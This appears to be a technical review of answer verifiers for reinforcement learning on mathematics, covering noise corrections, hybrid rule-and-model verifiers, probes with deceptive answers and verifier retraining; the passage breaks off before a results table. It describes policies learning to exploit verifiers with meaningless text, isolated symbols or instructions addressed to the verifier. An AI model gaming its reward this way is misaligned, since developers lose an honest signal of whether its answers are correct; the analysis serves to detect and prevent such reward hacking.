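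The forward correction makes the average update point in the right direction without recovering the reward. It weights accepted responses by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer averages 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75. Wrong answers lose probability, and correct answers gain it because the probabilities must add up to 1. The developer only needs to know the FNR, because a different FPR would change the size of the −0.75 but not its sign, as long as J is positive.

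Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate (FNR) during training with an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of them is enough. Suppose a verifier accepts 347 answers and rejects 653, and the model rechecks 65 of the rejected answers and finds six correct. That suggests the verifier rejected about 60 correct answers in total. If all the accepted answers are correct, the FNR is about 60/407, or 15%.

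Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2 when the false negatives depended on format, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They used learned reward models, estimated the models' error rates from data, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. These gains depend on the errors resembling the assumed noise. When Zhu and Kang trained on data in which 50% of the reference answers were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, and every method they tried scored more than 3 points below training on clean data on MATH-500.

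Exploitable false positives break the assumption more dangerously, because both corrections treat every wrong answer as equally likely to pass. In the example above, an exploit that always passes gets 1.27 under the backward correction, while a correct answer averages 1. Under the forward correction, the exploit gets +0.2 and a correct answer averages 0. Training would therefore favor the exploit, just as it would without any correction, when the exploit gets 1 and a correct answer averages 0.8. Updating the estimated FPR wouldn't help, because each correction would still apply the same rate to exploits and honest mistakes.

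A better formula is unlikely to solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is in general not enough to identify the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The paper's correction requires separate audits of which responses are correct. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the method from Cai and colleagues, or of the one from El Mansouri and colleagues, against an exploitable false positive.

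### A lax verifier or a strict one?

A lax verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones has a J of 0.90, while a strict one that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.80. If the errors are random, the lax verifier is better. On a problem that the policy solves 40% of the time, with groups of eight, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by 1.69 under the lax verifier and 1.55 under the strict one.

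Now suppose that the lax verifier's false positives all come from one kind of response that always passes, such as a particular way of listing candidates. At first, 5% of wrong answers take that form. The share grows as training rewards it:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Lax, before training | 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Lax, exploit in 15% of wrong answers | 15% | 5% | 0.80 |
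| Lax, exploit in half of wrong answers | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Lax, exploit in all wrong answers | 100% | 5% | −0.05 |

The lax verifier is no longer ahead once the exploit makes up 15% of wrong answers. By the last row, the exploit earns more reward than a correct answer, so even a policy that can solve every problem would gain reward by using it.

The strict verifier may make fewer errors over the same period. If its 20% false-negative rate comes from answer formats that the policy can avoid, J rises towards 1 as it does so. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer on a fifth of the problems and none on the others, the policy never learns from those problems. A developer who chooses the strict verifier should therefore break down its false negatives by answer type. False negatives also increase the relative reward for any remaining exploit, because a correct answer earns only 0.8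 on average. The strict verifier is the better choice only if its false-positive rate stays near zero on the trained policy's responses.

The lax verifier can still be preferable when the model would find it hard to learn to produce its false positives. For example, getting an answer that is off by one from a large reference answer usually requires most of the correct calculation. The developer has to find out which responses pass before using J to choose a verifier.

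### Reducing the cost of strictness

The easiest improvement is to state the required format in the prompt, including whether to reduce fractions, include units or round decimals. The policy can then learn to avoid many rejections that would otherwise be unpredictable. This doesn't help if the verifier rejects answers that follow the instructions, so developers should sample responses before training and check the rejected ones by hand.

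Removing spaces, line breaks and a final period before the comparison would address most of the failures that Xin found in default Math-Verify, with little risk of making a wrong answer pass. Broader fixes need more care, since a tolerance added to accept rounded decimals can create the off-by-one error. Xin's method can test for both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers because it produces correct and incorrect variants, and it runs without a GPU. Developers could apply it to every reference answer in their training set and repair or remove the problems whose correct variants are rejected.

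They could also choose the comparison method by answer type. In a sample of responses that Xin had people label, numeric comparison agreed with the labels on 99.2% of small numbers but only 91.7% of answers with square roots. Matching normalised strings did better on the roots, at 96.8%. By design, the sample included many responses on which the rules disagreed, so these figures are more useful for choosing between rules than for estimating error rates in training.

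Another option is to leave out problems whose answers are hard to check. Li and colleagues removed proofs and any problem whose reference answer was longer than 20 characters. Together with filters for duplicates and difficulty, this eliminated 94% of about a million candidates. The remaining 62,000 problems are easier to verify, but the policy gets no practice on the kinds of answers the filters removed.

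Rewriting a problem can simplify its answer without changing the mathematics. If the answer is (3 + √5)/2, the rewritten problem can ask for a + b + c, where the answer is written as (a + √b)/c with positive integers a, b and c. The verifier then only has to check for the integer 10, though an integer is also easier to guess. The new wording must also require the smallest possible c. Otherwise, a solver could write the same number as (6 + √20)/4 and answer 30, and the verifier would reject a correct solution.

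## Does adding a model-based check make the verifier safer?

Rule-based verifiers reject some correct answers over details such as a degree sign or the form of a fraction. A language model can often recognize that these answers are equivalent to the reference, so the usual hybrid verifier uses one to recheck answers that the rules reject. If the rules accept a response, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the model compares the answer with the reference and decides the reward. Huang et al. and *TinyV* both use this design.

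Running the rules first saves compute and protects easy correct answers from the model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Alone, the model accepted only 77% of correct answers, because small models can overthink simple cases. The rules alone accepted 94%, and the hybrid accepted 97%.

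However, the model can only turn rejections into acceptances, so a wrong answer passes if either the rules or the model accepts it. The hybrid produces fewer false negatives than the rules alone, but any exploit that works on the model also works on the hybrid.

### How the second check changes the error rates

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the model accepts after the rules have rejected them, and b the same share for correct answers. Then

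hybrid FPR = rule FPR + (1 − rule FPR) × a

hybrid FNR = rule FNR × (1 − b)

The invented rules from earlier have an FPR of 0.5% and an FNR of 14%. Adding a model with an a of 5% and a b of 60% gives a hybrid with an FPR of 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05, or about 5.5%, and an FNR of 0.14 × 0.40, or 5.6%. J, which measures how much learning signal remains under random errors, rises from 0.855 to 0.889, even though false positives become about eleven times as common.

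The model accepts only 5% of the wrong answers it reviews, but it reviews far more wrong answers than correct ones. Of 1,000 responses, 400 of them correct, the rules reject 56 correct answers and 597 wrong ones. The model then accepts about 34 of those correct answers and about 30 of the wrong ones, so almost half of the extra rewards go to wrong answers.

This balance depends on what share of the rejected answers is correct. Huang and colleagues included a random guesser as a baseline, and its precision is an estimate of that share. It was about 7% on DeepScaleR and averaged 17% over four datasets. The table shows what the same model would do with 1,000 rejected answers in different settings.

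| Source of the rejected answers | Share correct | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules, problems with 1% correct responses | 0.14% | 0.85 | 50 |
| DeepScaleR, from Huang and colleagues | About 7% | 42 | 47 |
| Average of four datasets, from Huang and colleagues | About 17% | 102 | 42 |
| Audit in *TinyV* | 38.5% | 231 | 31 |

In the first row, the model adds nearly 60 mistaken rewards for every correct answer it recovers. The problems in that row are also the ones where GRPO gives a lone accepted response the largest advantage. Before deciding whether to add a model, a developer can label a few hundred rejected responses by hand to estimate the share that are correct for a given training set.

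Even if all errors are random, the hybrid raises J only when

a < rule FNR × b / (1 − rule FPR)

In the example, the limit is 8.4%. If the policy learns the format that the rules expect and the rules' FNR falls to 5%, the limit drops to 3.0%, so adding a model that accepts 5% of wrong answers does more harm than good. Some models never meet the condition. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which the rules had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Even if that model recovered every correct answer that the rules rejected, the hybrid's J would be 0.664, versus 0.896 for the rules alone.

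### Requiring both checks to agree

A developer can instead accept an answer only if the rules and the model both accept it. Suppose the model catches half of the rules' false positives and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers that the rules accept.

| Design | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.5% | 14% | 0.855 |
| Either check can accept | 5.5% | 5.6% | 0.889 |
| Both checks must accept | 0.25% | 18.3% | 0.815 |

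The stricter hybrid has the lowest J, but an exploit has to fool both checks. Meaningless text that fools the model earns no reward if the rules reject it. Requiring both checks to agree raises the FNR, however, and helps little when the rules already have very few false positives. It makes more sense when the first check is lenient. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a pipeline, in which a general language model filters responses loosely and a specialized verifier then filters them strictly, but does not test it in training.

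Some developers already require agreement for proofs, where no simple rule can check the result. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) runs its verifier eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs do. If the runs erred independently, a flawed proof that passes a single run 30% of the time would pass all eight less than 0.01% of the time, but a valid proof that passes a single run 95% of the time would pass all eight only 66% of the time. However, runs of one model have the same weaknesses, so an exploit that always fools the model will pass all eight. Rules and a model are more likely to fail on different answers than two runs of the same model are.

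A verifier can also combine the two designs. Format rules could veto any response that isn't a single short answer that parses as mathematics, and the model could then judge only whether that answer equals the reference. This would block empty and meaningless responses while still accepting most correct answers written in different notation. It would also reject correct answers written in words, which matter because the audit in *TinyV* found that natural language in the answer or the reference was the leading cause of false negatives. Neither *TinyV* nor Huang and colleagues tested such a veto.

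*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) limits the model's influence in another way, by anchoring its graded scores to the rules' verdict. If the anchoring keeps every rejected response below every accepted one, the model cannot score a wrong answer above a correct answer that the rules accepted. But in a group where the rules accept nothing, GRPO would scale up small score differences among the rejected responses and reinforce whichever ones the model scored higher.

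### What the hybrid gained in training

Huang and colleagues (May 2025, later revised) provide the most detailed comparison of these designs. They began with a static test, scoring verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 responses from four datasets, with GPT-4o's judgments as labels. Those labels agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples.

On answers from a strong reasoning model, all three rule-based verifiers had the near-perfect precision mentioned earlier, but the average recall of 86% applies only to the simplest one, which mostly compares strings. The two that parse LaTeX averaged 92% and 93%. Among the four datasets, recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1, the hardest, where it ranged from 78% to 88%. It was lower still on general science questions, at 35% to 58%. Recall also fell as the model that wrote the answers became stronger, apparently because stronger models solve problems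 whose answers are more complicated to write.

In the static test, adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B behind Math-Verify raised recall by about three points. Huang and colleagues' statement that the hybrid kept precision above 98% is true on three of the datasets, but on Skywork-OR1 precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%. The share of rewards that would go to wrong answers on that dataset therefore nearly quadrupled.

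They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, with 1,024 problems per iteration and eight rollouts per problem. The best checkpoint averaged 55.0% over six mathematics benchmarks with rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. Huang and colleagues report that the gap did not close with more compute, so the extra training time alone probably doesn't explain it.

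The gain is plausible but uncertain. Scores rose from 15.3% to 20.4% on AIME 2024, from 37.5% to 41.2% on Minerva Math, and by 0.3 to 2.4 points on the other four benchmarks. However, the comparison uses the best checkpoint of each run, and Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. Results on other data also favor the hybrid. With general-verifier, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers, the hybrid gave 60.6% after training on Skywork-OR1, compared with 58.7% for the rules. On general science, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers, the hybrid gave 45.0% and the rules 41.4%.

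### When a more accurate verifier trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the small reasoning model that runs after the rule-based check. They sampled its judgments on answers to about 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them.

In the static test, the new verifier's recall on answers that the rules had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. If 17% of those answers were correct, as the guesser estimated, these averages imply that both versions accepted roughly 5% of the wrong ones. Fine-tuning therefore seemed to recover more correct answers without increasing false positives.

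This verifier did worse in training. As described earlier, its training reward diverged from the oracle reward near iteration 450, before the run collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6%, barely above the score with rules alone. The same verifier failed at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about step 200 on general science. Both policies ended up scoring below those trained with rules alone, and the science policy's 35.9% was also below the untrained model's 36.4%.

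A static test consists of serious attempts at an answer, so it measures how well a verifier separates correct answers from ordinary mistakes but can't detect a weakness to isolated symbols or meaningless text. The policy also has far more chances to find such a weakness, because 450 iterations of training produce about 3.7 million responses, while the static test had 2,000 per dataset.

Huang and colleagues then probed the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer, including isolated symbols, meaningless text, bare assertions of correctness and instructions addressed to the verifier. They tried each kind on 471 problems. The verifiers included xVerify, a family of models that Chen, Yu and colleagues (*xVerify*, 2025) trained to output a verdict without any reasoning. The table compares the results of these probes with those of training on DeepScaleR.

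| Model behind the rules | Precision and recall on rejected answers | Average success of deceptive answers | Average score after training | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68%, 49% | 12.3% | 57.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73%, 62% | 18.8% | 55.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 90%, 86% | 7.7% | 57.0% | No |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90%, 78% | 0.4% | Not reported | No |

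The verifier that failed was the easiest of the four to deceive, which suggests that probing is more informative than static accuracy. However, the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version of the small model, even though meaningless text fooled the original more often (20.8% of the time, versus 10.6%). Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model. That can't be the full explanation, because the same 7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned one.

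The averages may hide how reliably any single string works, because each kind of deceptive answer contained several. A 30% success rate could mean that every string works occasionally or that one works nearly always, and only a string that works nearly always offers the policy a dependable reward. Fine-tuning may also not be solely responsible for the collapse, because the prompts differed. The published prompt for untrained models includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, while the prompt for trained verifiers includes the question but omits that instruction.

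Other evidence suggests that a verifier with high static accuracy may still be unsafe, although low accuracy can rule a verifier out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In *Cooper* (2025), a small verifier reached 89.4% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. Yet one policy rewarded by a model alone averaged only 24.8% over five benchmarks and solved 36.3% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. To address this, *Cooper* updates the verifier during training.

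### Is a verifier that outputs only a verdict safer?

Huang and colleagues found no sign of exploitation when they trained with xVerify-3B-Ia after a rule-based check. The training and oracle rewards differed by at most 0.0036 at every reported step, and the gap did not grow. At step 550, the last reported, the policy solved 21.7% of AIME 2024 problems, slightly more than the best checkpoint of any other run on DeepScaleR.

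This is encouraging evidence from a single run, which continued for about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed. The gap is also a limited measure because it compares averages, so it is zero whenever a verifier wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects. The steady rise in AIME scores makes it unlikely that large errors were canceling out here.

xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which outputs only a verdict, while the other three in the table are generative and write reasoning first. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why this might matter. One is that deceptive text can steer the reasoning of a generative verifier, while a discriminative verifier has no reasoning to steer. The other is that training on a binary verdict teaches a model to ignore surface features, while training it to write explanations leaves it open to misleading cues of style.

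The first reason can only be a partial explanation. Two of the three generative verifiers were not exploited during training, so written reasoning doesn't guarantee failure. In the probes, deceptive answers fooled Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-72B 12.0% of the time, although the two models are the same size and both write reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs collapsed under a judge that gave only a binary verdict, so leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee safety either.

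That collapse is weaker evidence against the second reason, which concerns how a verifier learns and not just what it outputs. But the comparison between xVerify and the fine-tuned verifier doesn't isolate the training objective, because the two were trained on very different data. Chen and colleagues used 43,204 examples based on responses from 15 language models to 17 benchmarks. They rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms, added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, and applied more than 1,000 transformations to the sentences that stated the answers. Huang and colleagues used a single dataset and the verifier's own successful judgments. Varied data might teach a model to ignore surface features regardless of its output format. Deceptive answers fooled even the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, only 0.1% of the time, so size doesn't explain the difference.

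xVerify may also resist exploits partly because it is strict. In *VerifyBench*, xVerify-3B-Ia accepted only 57% of correct mathematics answers when it saw the whole response. General-verifier accepted 88%, yet its overall accuracy was lower, at 69% compared with 81%. A verifier that accepts more correct answers but has lower accuracy must be accepting many more wrong ones. Li and colleagues gave every verifier the prompt designed for xVerify, which may have put general-verifier at a disadvantage.

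A fair test would fine-tune one model twice on the same data, once to give a verdict immediately and once to reason first, and then compare how easily a policy exploits each version. *TinyV* has nearly this pair, a standard verifier that answers directly and a variant, trained from the same annotated examples, that writes an analysis first. Policies trained with the two performed about equally well, but training took 18.7 hours with the direct verifier and 53.7 hours with the variant. *TinyV* did not report whether either version resists deceptive answers. For now, the speed advantage of a verdict-only verifier is better established than its safety, and the evidence for xVerify comes from tests of xVerify itself.

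### How much training improves when a model recovers correct answers

*TinyV* started from an audit of 226,000 responses to problems from Big-Math, a large training dataset. Each response had a boxed answer that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. The audit counted a response as correct only if two language models both judged it correct, and 38.5% met that standard. A manual check of 200 of these responses confirmed the models' judgment on all but one. Because both models had to agree, the audit may have missed some correct answers.

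The false negatives removed a lot of learning signal. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for about 50% of problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. GRPO therefore learned nothing from the correct rollouts on the about 15% of problems where only the language models accepted any.

TinyV is a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the extracted answer, then outputs "True" or "False". Running it after Prime Verifier made each training step 6% longer and raised the average score over four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

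| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that *TinyV* introduced, each chosen because Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer to it. Without this benchmark, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training problems were also favorable, because all 5,000 had produced false negatives. The results show that a second check helps on problems that rules handle badly, but they are weak evidence of a general gain in mathematical ability.

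Gupta and Joshi point out that *TinyV* does not report the verifier's false-positive rate, so its main safety question also remains open. A language model was also used to grade HardVerify-Math. If that grader and TinyV accept some of the same wrong answers, part of the ten-point gain could come from the trained model learning to write those answers. This objection applies less to the smaller gains on the other benchmarks, which Prime Verifier graded.

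xVerify has a large advantage over rules in static tests but adds little as a reward. On the mathematics questions in its own test set, xVerify-3B-Ib was 96.2% accurate and Math-Verify 86.7%. Over all types of question the gap was much wider, 97.3% to 65.9%, but only because the test included multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles poorly. Used as a reward, xVerify improved on Math-Verify by just 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

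One likely reason is that the policy adapts. In the same study, as mentioned earlier, policies learned to box their answers for Math-Verify. A static test credits the model-based check for reading awkwardly formatted answers, but a policy can stop writing such answers during training. The second check therefore helps most when the answer itself is hard to compare, and least when only its formatting is unusual.

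### What the model should see

A developer also has to decide whether to give the model only the extracted answer or the whole response. *TinyV* and Huang et al. use the extracted answer, while xVerify can take the whole response and extract the answer itself.

*VerifyBench* compares the two on nearly 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the responses, which averaged 4,553 tokens, and human experts labeled them. When verifiers had to answer within eight tokens, showing xVerify-9B-C the whole response raised its overall accuracy from 89.1% to 91.0%. The gain was two points in physics and less than one in biology, and accuracy in chemistry fell slightly.

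Giving the verifier more text did not help in every case. The fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues recognized 94.0% of correct responses when it was given only the extracted answer, but 86.4% when it was given the full response. Long responses contain abandoned attempts and intermediate results, which may distract a small model.

Allowing a longer verdict also had mixed effects. xVerify-9B-C's accuracy in mathematics was 83.0% with a limit of eight tokens and 82.8% with a limit of about 4,000. General reasoning models such as Qwen3-14B gave no valid verdict on full responses within eight tokens. With the longer limit, Qwen3-14B had the highest overall accuracy of any verifier tested on full responses, at 91.1%. The right input format and output limit therefore depend on the model.

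These figures describe ordinary responses, and a different choice may be safer. Showing the checking model the whole response gives the policy thousands of tokens with which to influence the verdict. The model might also give credit for a correct value in the reasoning when the final answer is wrong. Li and colleagues told their annotators to mark such responses wrong, and the model's prompt during training should give the same instruction. However, a model that reads the whole response can recover an answer that the extraction step missed, and it can tell a self-correction from a hedge better than hand-written rules can.

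Extraction alone gives little protection. The policy fooled the fine-tuned verifier through the extracted answer, because nothing limited what that answer could contain. A length limit would have stopped the long meaningless strings, and a requirement that the answer parse as mathematics would have stopped the isolated symbols. Developers can safely show the verifier the question as well, because it is short and comes from the dataset, so the policy can't control it. The question helps the verifier decide, for example, whether 45° and π/4 are the same answer to a problem about angles.

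Showing a model less text also doesn't stop it from being lenient about the mathematics. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets that were only partly correct. If it were the second check in a hybrid verifier, it could override a rule that requires every element to match.

### Stronger models and larger training runs

Backing up the rules with a larger model may be safer, but size alone is not a reliable safeguard. In the probes by Huang and colleagues, the general Qwen2.5 models accepted deceptive answers 6.2% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.2% at 72 billion. The decline was uneven, and the 72-billion-parameter model still accepted one kind of deceptive answer 10% of the time. The mathematics-specialized versions accepted deceptive answers much more often at both sizes.

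A stronger verifier model helps most when the answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Math-Verify, general-verifier or the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. It used two datasets, DeepScaleR and a collection with harder-to-check answers. GPT-OSS-120B helped much more on the second, probably because many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers that rules can already check.

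The same paper includes a test of 168 answers on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed. Since o3 matched the correct labels on 94% of them, Math-Verify could match only about 6%. That figure doesn't measure Math-Verify's normal accuracy, because the test included only answers on which the two disagreed.

Some developers of large models already use more than rules to check answers. *TinyV* notes that ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 used a reasoning model to judge a varied set of verifiable questions. Meta's CWM uses two alternative equivalence checkers and shares the weakness of the usual hybrid. Neither example shows how often the extra check accepted wrong answers during training. The controlled comparisons by Huang and colleagues and in *TinyV* used policies with only seven billion parameters.

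For competition problems with numerical answers, a developer therefore has little reason to accept the added risk, since good rules already recognize most correct answers. For sets, formulas and answers in words, the rules may reject so many correct answers that a model is worth adding. A developer who adds one should probe it with empty and meaningless answers before training and measure its false-positive rate on the answers the rules reject, because those are the only answers it will check.

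## Can a verifier be retrained on the wrong answers it accepted?

Probing a model-based verifier before training won't reveal every weakness, and some appear only when a policy exploits them. The developer can then fine-tune the verifier to reject the wrong answers it accepted. Identifying the wrong answers is harder than fine-tuning, because many suspicious answers may be correct. The policy may also find a new exploit once the old one stops working.

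### The retraining loop

One round of retraining has six steps:

1. Save accepted responses from several points in the run. The most useful are those that the rules rejected and the model accepted, because the model alone is responsible for their rewards.
2. Label them with a trusted check that did not supply the reward, such as a person or a stronger model.
3. Add correct answers in unusual forms, such as unreduced fractions and answers in words, so that the verifier doesn't learn to reject everything unfamiliar.
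4. Fine-tune the verifier on the new examples together with its earlier training data.
5. Test it on the exploits it has just seen, on exploits kept out of its training data, and on ordinary correct and wrong answers.
6. Put the new verifier into the run and choose a checkpoint of the policy to continue from.

The split in step 5 should be by kind of exploit, because a policy that has found an exploit produces thousands of near-copies. If the developer divides these at random, the verifier can pass the test by memorizing them. A short training run against the new verifier is a harder test, because the policy can find weaknesses the developer did not think of.

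Some evidence supports training a verifier on the policy's own responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that a judge trained this way produced better policies than judges trained on other models' responses and than untrained judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. However, that method trains the judge before the policy, so it doesn't test retraining the judge repeatedly to fix its mistakes. Fine-tuning can also make a verifier easier to deceive. This happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one on its own successful judgments, perhaps because those examples did not include its mistakes.

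### What a new verifier does to a run in progress

Replacing the verifier changes which responses earn a reward, but it doesn't immediately change the policy. Whether the policy then unlearns the exploit depends on which other responses it produces. The table shows four groups of eight rollouts, assuming the old verifier always accepts the exploit and the new one never does.

| Group | Advantage of exploit, old verifier | Advantage of exploit, new verifier | Advantage of the other responses, new verifier |
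|---|---|---|---|
| 4 exploits, 4 correct | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 exploits, 1 correct | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 4 exploits, 4 ordinary wrong answers | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 exploits | 0 | 0 | None in group |

The new verifier pushes the policy away from the exploit only in groups that contain a correct answer. On problems the policy can't solve, it just stops rewarding the exploit. If an exploit has spread so far that only 1% of responses are correct, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer, and the verifier's rewards don't help the policy recover in those groups. A KL penalty toward the original model would still pull the policy back there, but a penalty toward a recent checkpoint could keep it near the exploit.

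Continuing from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread avoids most of this problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of restarting a policy after each round of retraining in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. They used a larger reward model in place of people so they could measure how far the trained reward had drifted from the intended one.

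Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover after exploiting the reward model again in the second round, and their average score under the larger model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Restarting discards the progress made since the checkpoint. However, Wolf and colleagues used a policy with only 410 million parameters, and a stronger policy might recover more easily.

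A restarted policy may also find exploits that the repair did not cover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards on newly initialized policies in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The new policies performed almost optimally in all three, but in the glucose simulation performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper therefore recommends training the new policy for about as long as the one used to repair the reward.

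When a retrained verifier replaces the old one, all the rollouts in a group need rewards from the same verifier, or identical exploits will get different advantages depending on when they were scored. The average training reward will probably drop at the switch because the new verifier rejects exploits that the old one accepted, even though the policy hasn't changed. Scoring a few batches with both verifiers shows how much of the drop comes from the change of verifier.

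### Why a disagreement is not a label

Step 2 is needed because some answers that the rules reject and the model accepts are correct. Ray calls a response that a faulty verifier accepts and a strict one rejects an "exploit candidate". In Ray's tests, nearly all the candidates were real errors because the strict verifier could read every correct answer. With ordinary rules, many candidates will be correct answers that the rules couldn't parse.

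Suppose that 79% of these disputed answers are correct, or 790 out of every 1,000. Labelling all 1,000 as wrong gives the verifier 790 mistaken labels and teaches it to reject whatever the rules reject. If it learns this perfectly, the hybrid accepts the same answers as the rules alone but uses more compute. Labelling them all as correct would instead train the verifier to accept the exploit.

The figure of 79% is realistic for some data. *Cooper* compared Math-Verify with the language model Qwen3-4B on a balanced set of correct and wrong answers, and its counts imply that between 77% and 83% of the answers the two disagreed about were correct. But Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong, so a developer should estimate the share of correct answers for their own run by labelling a sample of the disputed ones.

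The mix also changes as an exploit spreads. Suppose that, of every 1,000 ordinary responses, 100 are disputed and 79 of those are correct. Now let a growing share of all responses use an exploit that the rules reject and the model accepts:

| Share of all responses that use the exploit | Disputed answers per 1,000 responses | Share of disputed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 79% |
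| 1% | 109 | 72% |
| 5% | 145 | 52% |
| 10% | 190 | 37% |
| 50% | 550 | 7% |
| 90% | 910 | 1% |

Labelling every disputed answer wrong produces mostly incorrect labels when the exploit is just starting to spread, which is when repair would be most useful. Once half of the responses use the exploit, 93% of these labels are correct, but the policy is already much harder to recover. The 7% of answers that are mislabelled still matter because they are the unusual correct answers that the developer added the verifier model to recognize.

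A good checker still makes mistakes. If it judges 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones accurately, then in the original mix it labels about 200 of the 210 wrong answers as wrong, along with about 40 of the 790 correct ones, so about 17% of its "wrong" labels are mistaken. With 99% accuracy, about 4% are mistaken. The checker may also share the verifier's weakness, in which case it will label the exploit as correct however high its average accuracy.

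Grouping similar answers makes human labelling more practical. If 400 disputed answers are copies of one meaningless response, a person needs to read only a few of them and can spend more time on answers that look like mathematics. The correct answers that labellers find can supply the unusual positive examples in step 3. The developer should also limit how many copies enter the training set.

Requiring two checks to agree reduces labelling errors but can remove the most useful examples. To train its initial verifier, *Cooper* collected 65,000 responses from 11 language models and kept the 58,700 on which the rule-based Math-Verify and the language model Qwen3-4B agreed. This excluded every answer that Math-Verify rejected and Qwen3-4B accepted, including correct answers that only Qwen3-4B recognized and any wrong answers that only Qwen3-4B wrongly accepted.

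### How Cooper updates its verifier

*Cooper*, from August 2025, avoids the labelling problem by manufacturing its wrong answers. Its verifier, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the whole response. It outputs a score, and a sigmoid function σ converts this into a number p between 0 and 1. Before the policy's training begins, VerifyRM learns from the 58,700 labelled responses with the loss

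−y × log p − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This loss is small when p is close to the label.

Each step of policy training then has two stages. In the first, the policy writes 16 responses to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy using p as the reward. In the second, *Cooper* updates VerifyRM. For each problem, it picks a response that Math-Verify accepts and asks an assistant language model to rewrite the reasoning so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten response, the assistant tries again. VerifyRM then learns from the pair with the loss

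−log σ(score of the correct response − score of the rewritten response)

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.02 if the correct response scores 4 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. This suits GRPO, whose advantages are also relative, but the loss doesn't directly teach the verifier to give a particular exploit a low score.

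The experiments used 10,000 problems and two small policies. The table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

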